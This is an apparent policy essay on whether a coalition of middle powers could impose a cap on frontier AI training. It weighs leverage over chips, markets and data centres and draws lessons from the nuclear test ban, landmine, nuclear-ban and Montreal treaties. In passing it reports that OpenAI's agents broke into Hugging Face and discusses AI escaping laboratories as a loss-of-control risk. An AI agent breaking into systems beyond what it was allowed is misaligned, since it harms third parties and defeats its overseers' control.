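The treaty also needs a rule for what happens when members can't agree. If the cap then ends, a leader that wants to race only has to block the renewal. If the cap continues, a leader that is content with its position can block every relaxation. The ceiling could instead rise by a small step after each failed vote, say doubling every two years. Starting from 10^25, it would pass 10^26 in six to eight years. No country could then use a veto to hold the others back permanently, but the ceiling would rise even if nobody had shown that larger models were safe.

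## What leverage a coalition would have over the United States and China

States without frontier AI can bargain over a cap only if Washington and Beijing have some reason to listen to them. Brookings argues, optimistically, that middle powers can keep some freedom of choice by working together, though none can match American or Chinese AI alone. Stopping two superpowers from building what they want is much harder.

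### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from Conjecture and ControlAI, is the most detailed plan for doing so. The researchers who described Vassal's Wager propose it as an alternative to that bet. MIRI's draft treaty has the United States and China as founders, but this plan assumes that neither will sign at first. It leaves the rules on training and inspection to a separate agreement, and suggests that Articles IV to IX of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would suffice.

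Members would first stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and restrict imports of AI services from them. The Chemical Weapons Convention is one precedent, since its members may not sell certain chemicals to non-members.

If a country pursued dangerous AI research outside the inspection system, the members would first tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, a broad embargo, and finally complete economic isolation. The treaty would specify in advance which breach leads to which penalty, so a superpower would know what to expect. Because all members would impose the penalty together, the superpower would have to spread its retaliation over the whole coalition.

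As a last step, members would treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and in extreme cases could claim a right to use force against it in self-defence.

None of this would take effect until the members had at least 20% of both the world's GDP and its population. A government could sign early, show others that it was willing, and lose almost nothing if the treaty never took effect. That removes the fear of facing a superpower's anger alone, but it only partly solves the free-rider problem, because a state whose signature isn't needed to reach the threshold may still prefer to let others sign.

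### Why a superpower might join

Under the plan, pressure to join should build as the coalition grows, because each new member increases the disadvantages of staying outside. Eventually either superpower could badly damage the other by joining, since the one left out would face the coalition and its main rival together.

The earlier scoring of the race shows when this would work. An even race with no risk of losing control was worth 25 points to each superpower, compared with 0 for the present balance. Suppose isolation lowers a racing superpower's score by 30 points. Racing would then be worth −5, so both would be better off joining together and scoring 0.

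Joining first is risky, though, because a superpower that stops while its rival carries on scores −50 if the rival succeeds. It should go first only if the rival's chance of success under the embargo is below 10%. If that chance were 50%, going first would be worth −25 and neither superpower would join first. The coalition therefore needs an embargo that almost always works, or a way for both superpowers to join on the same day.

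A coalition also needs to act early because, according to the plan, leaders who believe superintelligence is within reach may accept even complete isolation for a chance of total victory. If isolation cost the United States 5% of its income for four years, the total would be about $6 trillion. A president who saw a one-in-ten chance of an advantage worth two years of national income would expect to break even.

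### Who can reach 20%

The International Monetary Fund estimates that world output was about $117 trillion in 2025, and the UN puts the world's population at about 8.2 billion. A coalition would need roughly $23.4 trillion in output and 1.65 billion people. In the table, which uses rounded figures and market exchange rates, the "rich group" is the EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia.

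| Members | GDP | Share | Population | Share | Treaty starts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich group | $35.4 trillion | 30% | 0.76 billion | 9% | No |
| India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil | $8.5 trillion | 7% | 2.46 billion | 30% | No |
| EU and India | $25.2 trillion | 22% | 1.91 billion | 23% | Yes |
| Rich group and India | $39.5 trillion | 34% | 2.23 billion | 27% | Yes |
| Rich group, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil | $39.8 trillion | 34% | 1.75 billion | 21% | Yes |
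| United States and China | $50 trillion | 43% | 1.76 billion | 21% | Yes |

The rich group passes the GDP test easily but is nearly 900 million people short. India alone could fill the gap. The next three most populous non-frontier states, Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria, have about 780 million people between them, which would not be enough. Kenya and South Africa, which signed the September call, would add only about 120 million.

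The population test would therefore put India in a strong position to set terms, and India is the kind of country with most reason to fear exclusion. It rejected the nuclear treaty as unequal, and the MIRI articles that the coalition plan borrows would restrict even small Indian start-ups. An Indian government would probably want a higher ceiling, a vote on changes and an end date before it signed.

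The route without India is more fragile. With Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, the coalition passes the population test by about 100 million people. Each of the four has more than twice that many, so any one of them could hold up the treaty unless another large country took its place. Washington would also know which countries to approach with a better offer.

A coalition could pass the test without being strong. The EU and India could start the treaty with 22% of world output, against the superpowers' 43%. The test also doesn't take chips into account, so these two members would pass it without Taiwan, South Korea or Japan.

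### Chips and the machines that make them

MIRI argues that an agreement on superintelligence can work without worldwide adoption if its members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. In MIRI's version, the United States belongs to the coalition, which makes this condition fairly easy to meet. A coalition of middle powers would control the Dutch lithography machines and most of the world's advanced chip factories, but American companies design the chips and own most of the clouds.

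Cutting off chipmaking supplies would also affect the two countries unevenly. Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, in an October essay for *Foreign Affairs* carried in Chinese by Huxiu as *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), say the two superpowers have nearly opposite weaknesses: the United States has the best chips and models but an ageing power grid and too few minerals, while China has plenty of electricity and factories but lacks the most advanced chips. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, so a new Dutch embargo would change much less there than in America. Members could still hurt China by refusing to service older lithography machines and by withholding Japanese materials. But if they cut off both countries, the United States would probably lose more at first, and American officials would accuse them of helping China win the AI race.

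A complete embargo would stop the growth of a superpower's computing power without taking away any chips it already had. Epoch AI estimates that sales of AI computing power grow 2.5-fold a year, which implies that the installed stock grows at about the same rate. After one year of embargo, the United States would have 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have had, and 16% after two years. Its developers could still repeat training runs of today's size.

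Better training methods would also keep raising what those chips could do. At the slowest rate cited earlier, methods improve threefold a year. Chips and methods together then give a 7.5-fold gain a year, or about 2.9 doublings, which an embargo would cut to about 1.6. At the fastest rate, sixtyfold a year, an embargo would cut the total from 7.2 doublings to 5.9. The true effect would be somewhat larger, because researchers need chips for the experiments that produce better methods. Still, an embargo on chips alone would slow the race but probably not stop it.

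The United States could replace most of what it lost. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona, and the American government could force those plants to keep working if it felt threatened. Micron could make more high-bandwidth memory. A new plant takes roughly two to four years to build and bring to full output. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* similarly predicts that the superpowers would have their own supply chains within a few years.

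Replacing ASML's lithography machines would take longer, perhaps five to ten years. But ASML makes the light sources for these machines in San Diego, so the United States could respond to a Dutch embargo by withholding them, which would stop ASML from building new machines for anyone. Plants that already have the machines could run them for some time, though this would get harder without ASML's engineers and spare parts.

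According to Winter-Levy and colleagues, supply-chain chokepoints are most valuable in the futures where AI most threatens middle powers' economic and political standing. They cite Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a big bet that succeeded. Taiwan took decades to reach its present position, so a country without a chokepoint today is unlikely to build one in time for it to matter.

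### Markets, sites and go-betweens

Closing members' markets to American AI would hurt its developers because they need revenue and investors. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt note that the United States funds AI through capital markets, while China relies on state banks and debt. A closed European market could therefore frighten investors in American developers, but it would have less effect on a Chinese developer that gives its models away and borrows from a state bank. The superpowers can't build a substitute for foreign customers. Market access would stop giving the coalition leverage only when the most valuable use of AI was research inside the laboratories and sales mattered less.

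Members would also lose a lot, because they would be imposing on themselves something like the cut-off of June 2026, for much longer. Chatham House's hedge of using several suppliers wouldn't help, because the treaty would restrict both American and Chinese services. Hospitals could keep running downloaded models, which would reduce the loss.

A country that hosts American data centres could switch them off or put inspectors in them. This would hurt the United States more than China, which has electricity to spare. Leicht estimates that a large data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build, which suggests how long the host's advantage would last, although limits on the American grid might extend it. A host could use the threat only once, because no developer would build there again.

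Mineral producers have some influence too. China has a near-monopoly on several critical minerals and used it to retaliate against American tariffs, so the United States needs other suppliers. Kazakhstan could bargain with its reserves, but new mines elsewhere would eventually weaken its position.

These are rough judgements of how much each lever would hurt and how long it would last:

| Lever | Effect on the United States | Effect on China | Time until a substitute |
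|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Large for new plants | Mostly limited to older machines | 5 to 10 years |
| Advanced chips and memory | Large | Moderate | 2 to 4 years |
| Members' markets | Lost sales and nervous investors | Smaller | None, but matters less if AI is mainly used for research |
| Data-centre sites | Moderate | Small | About 2 years |
| Brokering | Depends on its wish to talk | Depends on its wish to talk | Until the two settle matters directly |

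Brokering requires the fewest resources of these options. The NUS Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* recommends that middle powers encourage safety cooperation with both sides through academic exchanges, non-governmental organisations and shared digital projects. It acknowledges that old alliances and mistrust of Beijing lead Western countries to turn to Silicon Valley first, but suggests they might join as many AI safety groups as they can, much as they sign multiple free-trade agreements. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain should advance this cooperation and that the Manchester Compact gives it an opportunity to do so.

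A broker can't make anyone accept a cap. But as the scoring example showed, two superpowers may both prefer a joint stop and still be afraid to stop first. A neutral draft and an agreed date could then do more to help them stop than another round of sanctions.

### Pressure on one member at a time

Leicht objects that members would gain a lot by defecting from the plan. Imposing penalties together spreads the retaliation across members only if the superpower retaliates against all of them, and Washington could offer one member a trade deal while threatening another with tariffs. The plan's creators have conceded that their first version didn't deal with this, and they suggest very heavy penalties for members that leave.

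An insurance fund might work better against a threat to a single member. Suppose the United States punished the Netherlands for an ASML embargo with measures that cost the Dutch a tenth of their output, or about $130 billion a year. A coalition of the rich group and India could cover that loss with about 0.3% of its income. The fund would fail if Washington hit every member that hard at once, because no member could afford to compensate the others, but tariffs on a third of the world economy would also hurt Americans.

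The states with the most leverage are mostly those that would risk the most by using it, because they depend on the United States for military protection, which money can't replace. Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced chips, and the United States is the only country likely to help it much against a Chinese invasion. Taiwan also could not easily sign the treaty, because most governments don't recognise it as a state. South Korea and Japan rely on American troops and nuclear weapons, and the Netherlands relies on NATO. India is much freer to anger the United States, but it has no company like TSMC or ASML.

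### The Pax Silica letter

The American government has started asking its partners for exclusive loyalty. It launched Pax Silica last year to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals, and about two dozen countries have joined, including Japan, South Korea and Australia. In July Xi Jinping launched a rival, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Kazakhstan is the only country known to belong to both.

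A draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in the Jerusalem Post, urges the 35 countries that signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June to "choose deliberately" and tells them that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The draft doesn't mention China, but an American official told Reuters that it was meant to make clear "you can't have it both ways".

The letter's ban on conflicting initiatives would cover the coalition treaty, because Pax Silica promotes joint projects and common export controls that keep technology from China, while the coalition would also keep it from the United States. South Korea or Japan would have to leave Pax Silica, or expect to lose their place in it, when the treaty took effect.

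The punishment in the letter is fairly mild. Pax Silica isn't binding, and its members mainly get access to shared investment projects. The signal that a country was no longer a trusted ally would do more harm. Officials may also change the letter or never send it.

Washington would find it harder to punish a joint statement on safety than an embargo. Australia signed the September call while belonging to Pax Silica. A coalition that drafted standards and asked for inspections could probably grow quite large before its members had to choose between it and Washington.

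### Force against a nuclear power

The claimed right of self-defence has the weakest legal basis of anything in the plan. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may strike first when an attack is clearly about to happen, but a training run in Texas is not an attack, and its consequences may be months away and uncertain. Coalition members could agree to treat a training run as an attack, but they could not take away the rights of countries that hadn't signed, and the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it.

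MIRI's draft has the same legal problem, but in it the United States and China would be the enforcers rather than the targets. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XII*, a web version of the draft's article on "protective actions", lets a member act against any country that is developing superintelligence, whether or not that country has signed. Outside emergencies, members should first try steps such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. These steps may be workable when the United States and China jointly confront a smaller state, but if a coalition of middle powers appealed to the council, both of its targets would have a veto.

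The coalition's military prospects are poor too. Delaney thought even China had only a 60% chance of delaying American development by six months or more, and China has far better means of sabotage than Canada or Brazil. Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons, but Britain's submarines carry American-made missiles. A failed attack could start the great-power war the treaty was supposed to prevent.

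The plan includes force partly because a coalition might not form fast enough to succeed through trade alone. In its darker scenarios, economic measures slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to build a military deterrent. But the prospect of force would probably do more to drive members away from the treaty than to deter the superpowers. A Brazilian or Indonesian government might agree to an export ban but refuse any text that seemed to authorise bombing the United States. The coalition would lose little by dropping the threat, since few people would believe it.

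### How dependent the members already are

In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 24 November 2026), Gideon Rachman doubts the wider idea of middle powers acting together. He argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse.

Dependence on the United States and China is a serious objection to the treaty's later stages, because a country that needs American weapons, American cloud computing and Chinese minerals would have trouble surviving an embargo against both suppliers. It is a weaker objection to starting the process. If dependence keeps growing, as Rachman expects, the coalition will have less leverage each year, so a government that thinks it may ever want to use that leverage should prefer to use it soon. The government could also begin with steps that expose it to little retaliation,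 such as signing a treaty that isn't yet in force.

Rachman's pessimism fits the Dutch and Taiwanese cases best and India less well, since India trades with both the United States and China, has its own nuclear weapons and could decide by itself whether the population test succeeds.

### What Washington and Beijing have signalled

A coalition would need less leverage if the superpowers were already moving towards limits. Their language has changed since September. *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that, before a summit that month, Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Within two days the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China that was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz,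 2026). On 20 November, the day after seeing Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails".

Trump didn't say what the guardrails were. Ordoñez (2026), in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, found little in his press conference beyond a joint statement of unity on some issues. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such a rule would limit how armies use AI but not what laboratories may train.

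Four days before Trump's remark, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with what people expect and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk yet from such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But some readers may take the warning as the journal's own opinion, and it does not call for slowing down.

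The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks of losing control of AI well before the warning. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an article on *Qiushi*'s website (Zhong, 2026, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*) said that more and more people regarded loss of control as a real risk. It blamed the accident partly on America's preference for markets over safety. It asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency plans, and said that the risk was no reason to refuse to develop AI.

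Beijing also sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back (Thorbecke 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). States without frontier models may therefore have a small advantage in proposing one. Chinese officials can easily dismiss a proposal from Anthropic as self-serving, but they would find it harder to dismiss one from Brazil, Kenya and India that way, because China is seeking those countries' goodwill with open-weight models and a new international organisation.

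### A target the members and the superpowers could share

Washington and Beijing are closer on misuse than on any other AI danger. At the September summit, Xi told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) suggests that Beijing sees people using AI to tear society apart as a more immediate threat than rogue machines.

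Biological weapons are the most promising area for agreement between the United States and China. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, thinks the two can cooperate on dangers such as terrorists' use of AI even though they can't yet agree on AI's most serious risks. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations also sees a catastrophic risk to both countries if a non-state group used AI to make a biological weapon. But Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks* quotes his warning that China has little willingness to make and keep robust commitments on AI safety. Cyberattacks are less promising because neither government can easily call for restraint while both test frontier models for their own hacking, as Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) points out.

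A training cap low enough to prevent misuse would break up the coalition because it would hold back open-weight models in India, Indonesia and Nigeria, whose populations the treaty needs. A narrow agreement on biological weapons would avoid this problem, but the superpowers might reach one without outside pressure.

A cap to prevent one state's dominance suits the coalition's members best and the superpowers least. According to the plan, a government would be hard to bribe if it expected superintelligence to end its independence even if everything went well. That is probably true of a government that believed this. But Japan or the United Arab Emirates may expect to do well under American dominance, so Washington could tempt them to leave the coalition.

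Loss of control looks like the best compromise. Every joint text that non-frontier states have signed mentions it, *Qiushi* now discusses it in the strongest terms, and a superpower can accept a limit for this reason without admitting it had planned to dominate anyone. A trade deal offers little protection against an AI that nobody can stop, so a member that takes the danger seriously has less reason to defect. Few governments seem to take it that seriously yet, and a coalition based on mild concern would probably break up at the first serious tariff threat.

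The hard part would be getting the two superpowers to agree on what to limit. Both already say that people should stay in control of AI, but that requires little of them. A rule restricting automated AI research would interfere with Anthropic's current work, and Chinese companies have similar ambitions. jacquesthibs reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

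## What states without nuclear weapons gained in arms control

Most countries had no nuclear weapons during the Cold War, but fallout from other countries' tests still reached them. Some spent years trying to restrain the United States and the Soviet Union. Their record is useful evidence on whether states without frontier AI could influence the United States and China, though a few cases can't settle the question.

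### Nehru's standstill

On 1 March 1954, Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, was far more powerful than its designers expected. According to *Unfinished Business*, a history of the test ban by the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, the test contaminated nearby islanders and gave Japanese fishermen severe radiation sickness, which killed at least one of them.

A month later India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called in parliament for an immediate "standstill agreement" on test explosions, even if limits on making and storing the bombs took longer. He also wanted the nuclear powers to publish what they knew about the bombs' effects, and he urged countries that didn't make the weapons to speak out too. The UN Disarmament Commission's *Fourth Report of the Disarmament Commission* (1954) reproduces his proposals.

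India had little else to bargain with. It conceded in its covering letter that only "the Powers principally concerned" could solve the problem. Those powers were discussing disarmament in a private subcommittee with France and Canada. When the Soviet Union proposed adding India, China and Czechoslovakia to the subcommittee, the commission rejected the proposal by ten votes to one. The commission printed India's letter as an annex to its report.

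In February 1955 an MP asked the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, to support suspending nuclear tests during the disarmament talks, but he refused (Hansard, 1955). Testing continued, and by 1958 the three nuclear powers had carried out 321 tests.

Protest inside those countries had more effect. Researchers found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, in the teeth of American and European children. In 1957 an American group called SANE launched with a newspaper advertisement demanding an immediate halt to testing, and the next year more than 10,000 people arrived at Britain's nuclear weapons centre at the end of a protest march from London. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned his president that "the slight military gains" from more testing would be "outweighed by the political losses" (quoted in Peace and Health Blog, *From the Partial Test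 Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World*, 2023). In autumn 1958 the three powers stopped testing and began to negotiate a permanent ban.

The pause in nuclear testing lasted less than three years. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) attributes its end to uncertainty about verification, domestic pressure to resume, and each side's wish to beat the other in public opinion. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States soon followed. By the end of 1962 the two countries had exploded another 132 bombs in the atmosphere.

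### Eight neutrals in Geneva

In March 1962 a new disarmament committee met in Geneva. According to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, it had five members from NATO, five from the Soviet bloc and eight non-aligned ones. The eight were Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (Egypt). Each now had a seat, which India had lacked in 1954.

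The talks had stalled over inspection. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted international control posts and visits to suspicious sites. The Soviet government thought this would let in spies. On 16 April the eight proposed a compromise in which each country would run its own observation posts and an international scientific commission would assess the data. The proposal left unclear whether a country had to admit inspectors or could choose whether to invite them. As a Western delegate told the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, the memorandum was only a set of suggestions. Its vagueness probably helped the eight governments agree on it.

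The memorandum's ambiguity also made it easy to exploit. Moscow said it accepted the text and read it as making inspection voluntary. The Americans disputed that reading but still did not commit themselves to the memorandum. In the US State Department's confidential *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee* that May, the delegates told Washington that they had hedged everything they said about the memorandum while "creating impression that we too are seriously exploring its potentialities". They advised that any new American move should be "at least superficially" related to it. The dispute over the memorandum's meaning also suited them because it deterred the eight states that wrote it from explaining what they had meant.

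Still, the neutrals had some effect. One speaker in a UN debate later that year said the memorandum had "certainly unfrozen the situation" (United Nations record). When President Kennedy's advisers discussed their next offer, Ambassador Arthur Dean pointed out that the neutrals expected concessions and a comprehensive treaty (US State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting With President Kennedy*). The United States then offered to cut the number of control posts worldwide from about 180 to 80. But the secretary of state attributed this to new technical data (record held by the National Security Archive), so it is weak evidence that the neutrals changed American policy.

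In November 1962, 37 non-nuclear states demanded at the UN that atmospheric tests end by 1 January 1963 and that any partial treaty come with a temporary halt to underground tests. The deadline passed without an agreement.

### The treaty of 1963

The treaty that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It did not ban underground tests, or even impose the temporary halt on them that the 37 states had asked for. The nuclear powers then carried out well over a thousand underground tests.

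Historians differ on how much the pressure mattered. Wittner, in *Looking Back*, calls public concern a key factor in the pause of 1958. He also gives much credit for the treaty to Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-chair of SANE. Cousins carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and helped draft the speech that opened the final talks. *The Power of Protest* goes further, saying that a history of nuclear restraint without the disarmament movement would be like a history of civil rights laws without the civil rights movement. UNIDIR gives more weight to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and thinks the talks might have dragged on for years without it.

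These accounts are compatible. The crisis explains why the two leaders reached an agreement when they did, and the protests help explain why they agreed to ban the tests that produced most of the fallout. Neither explanation attributes much of the outcome to the eight neutral states.

Poorer countries may have mattered more than the Geneva record suggests. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes a telegram from Averell Harriman, who negotiated the treaty in Moscow. He thought Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to join so that China would be isolated on a "highly emotional subject to underdeveloped nations". If Harriman was right, these governments influenced a superpower because it was competing for their approval. China is now using its open-weight models to compete for the same kind of approval.

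Australia and New Zealand later helped end France's nuclear tests in the atmosphere. France had refused to join the Partial Test Ban Treaty and kept testing above the Pacific until 1974, by which time the two countries had taken it to the International Court of Justice. It then moved its tests underground, as the superpowers had.

### Fallout and loss of control

Of the three capability targets, loss of control is the most similar to the test ban. Fallout drifted over countries that had no say in the tests and got nothing from them, just as an AI that escaped from a laboratory could harm countries that never used it.

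But fallout was already doing harm, and scientists could measure it. Parents in the United States and Japan could read how much strontium was in children's teeth. The AI Security Institute's warning to Burnham included no such measurement, and the accidents so far, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, have been small. Fallout also fell on American voters, who wrote to their senators in large numbers. Foreign governments might therefore achieve more by producing evidence that worries Americans than by lobbying the White House. Leicht's warning applies here too, since opponents could dismiss the evidence as a European import.

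Verification is also harder for AI. In the 1955 exchange with Churchill, the MP John Strachey called a test ban "self-policing" because scientists could detect nuclear explosions anywhere. That was roughly true in the atmosphere, and the 1963 treaty needed no inspectors. Training runs are more like underground tests. A satellite may spot a large data centre, but someone has to go inside to learn what it is computing. The superpowers failed to agree on on-site inspections for underground tests. In late 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three a year, Kennedy wanted more, and the comprehensive ban stalled.

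The comparison fails most seriously over how much has to be given up. The superpowers moved their nuclear tests underground and kept both their weapons and the means of improving them. A cap that worked against loss of control would have to stop the research itself. The equivalent of testing underground would defeat its purpose, because companies could stop releasing risky models but keep using them internally.

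UNIDIR thinks the treaty made disarmament harder, because moving the tests out of sight removed the public's most visible reminder of the arms race. A weak AI agreement could have a similar effect. If it ended the accidents that the public sees but didn't limit automated research, the countries that had pushed for it would find it much harder to get a second agreement.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) finds arms control useful as a source of techniques but a poor guide to why rivals would accept a halt. For that it prefers the example of wartime alliances, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Germany, in which a worse danger made old enemies cooperate. The Cuban missile crisis gives this view some support. The view also leaves weaker states with a smaller role, because a halt would depend on how frightened Washington and Beijing are. MIRI concedes that AI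 is a less clear and less external threat than an army. A further problem with the comparison is that the Soviet Union joined the alliance only after Germany had invaded it, and a similar warning from AI could come too late.

### Landmines: a ban without the great powers

The campaigners against landmines took another approach and went ahead without the reluctant powers. Canada led talks outside the UN's usual disarmament forum, where any member can block a decision. The United States asked for exceptions, notably for the mines protecting South Korea, and the other governments refused. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts, but the United States, China and Russia did not join.

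The governments in Paris this November instead accepted a weaker text than the September call and got OpenAI and Anthropic to sign it.

The American record only partly supports the claim, made by supporters of the mine ban, that its stigma reaches countries outside the treaty. Landmine Monitor (2025) reports that the United States broke a 32-year moratorium on exporting antipersonnel mines when it sent them to Ukraine in 2024. Keeping the moratorium for so long suggests some sensitivity to the stigma. But it began in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty can't have caused it, and the United States broke it when it had a strong enough military reason.

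Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have withdrawn from the Mine Ban Treaty since December 2025, citing the threat from Russia. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Ukraine says it has suspended its participation, which the treaty doesn't allow. The ban still binds 162 countries, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The countries that left were those with a dangerous neighbour outside the treaty, and a coalition for an AI cap would have two such states outside it from the start.

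Among the AI capabilities that states might cap, those that enable misuse are the closest parallel to landmines. Mines, like the models that the Artex attackers used, are cheap and widely available, and most of their victims are civilians. The parallel is fairly loose, though, because armies lay most mines and governments care about their reputations, while a ransomware gang doesn't. Mines also have no peaceful use, so members of the mine ban gave up only a weapon, whereas a low training cap would deprive hospitals of better models.

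The Ottawa method would not work for a training cap. A country that bans mines makes its own fields safer whatever the United States does, but banning large training runs at home does not protect it from a laboratory abroad.

### The nuclear ban of 2017

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons applied the Ottawa method to nuclear weapons. Its supporters were tired of waiting for the disarmament that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) counts 101 countries that had joined or signed by November 2026, more than half of the world's countries. None of the nine nuclear-armed states is among them, and all nine are investing heavily in their arsenals.

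The nuclear powers have so far conceded nothing to the members of the nuclear ban treaty. At the treaty's first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December, the members adopted a declaration against "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). They also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but left its long-term funding unresolved (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026).

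Supporters reply that norms take time. The Ban Monitor points out that countries have recently been joining the new treaty at about the same pace as they joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention when those treaties were the same age. The comparison is favorable to the new treaty, because Washington and Moscow backed both of the older ones from the beginning.

Nuclear disarmament is the closest precedent for a cap on superintelligence that its owner could control, because in both cases weaker states ask the strongest ones to give up a source of power over everyone else. The request would be easier to grant for superintelligence in one respect, since nobody has it yet and there would be nothing to dismantle. It might also be harder, because great powers' nuclear weapons mostly deter each other, while each side may hope that superintelligence would let it win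 outright.

The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have much of the world's leverage over chips, so their absence from the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons should worry anyone planning a coalition. When 122 states voted to adopt the treaty in 2017, the Netherlands cast the only vote against it, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. Japan and South Korea oppose it as well. All three countries rely on American protection, which has kept them out of the treaty and would also discourage them from joining a chip embargo. All 54 African states support the treaty, but they have little that the nuclear powers need.

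India was the first country to call for a standstill, but it now has its own bomb and opposes the prohibition. A government that wants a cap while it is behind may want it less if it catches up.

### Montreal and the threat to trade

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a more encouraging precedent for the coalition plan's penalties. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. The original text of UNEP's *Article 4* required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect. From 1993, developing-country members could not export CFCs to non-members. Later bans would cover products that contained CFCs.

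According to Brack's *Trade and the Montreal Protocol*, the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions were meant to get more countries to join and to stop the industry from moving to countries that hadn't. The negotiators later disagreed about which aim had mattered more. A non-member that could show it was obeying the limits was exempt from the restrictions. That clause would be worth copying in an AI treaty, since Taiwan can't easily sign one but could comply with it.

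Nearly every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and its trade measures probably helped. But conditions were favorable, mainly because substitutes were available. If a country earned $100 million a year from exporting refrigerators and switching to another coolant cost $20 million a year, staying out would lose it more money than joining once members made up more than a fifth of its export market. If switching cost $80 million, members would have to make up more than four-fifths. Chemical companies had candidate substitutes by the late 1980s, and the largest, DuPont, stood to sell them.

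The United States, the largest producer of CFCs, was also on the coalition's side and had already banned most aerosol uses. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, even if no other country made cuts. In the earlier example of an AI cap, by contrast, the leading state would lose more than it gained. The United States joined the Montreal Protocol without having to be threatened, so the protocol's success is weak evidence of whether trade penalties could coerce it.

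The treaty could therefore start only once it had at least eleven members that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. The AI coalition's test of 20% of output and population is much easier to pass because it doesn't measure AI. If the test required two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, the AI treaty could not start without the United States, whose companies have about half or more.

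Customs officers could find CFCs in a refrigerator but could not tell whether a factory had cleaned a circuit board with them. In 1993 the parties to the Montreal Protocol gave up on banning products made with CFCs but not containing them. Smuggling was a problem even for the chemicals themselves. Most of what AI produces is like the circuit board, made with AI but not containing it. A coalition could keep out an American company's models, but not easily the drugs or software designed with them.

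Developing countries did win something under the protocol, because they were able to spoil the agreement. The 1987 text gave them ten extra years to comply, but China and India still stayed out, and their growing demand for refrigerators could have undone much of the benefit. In June 1990, as Gallagher describes, representatives of sixty countries met in London to renegotiate the agreement, and the rich members agreed to a fund that would cover poorer members' switching costs. They promised $160 million over three years, and $80 million more if China and India joined. Both joined within about two years.

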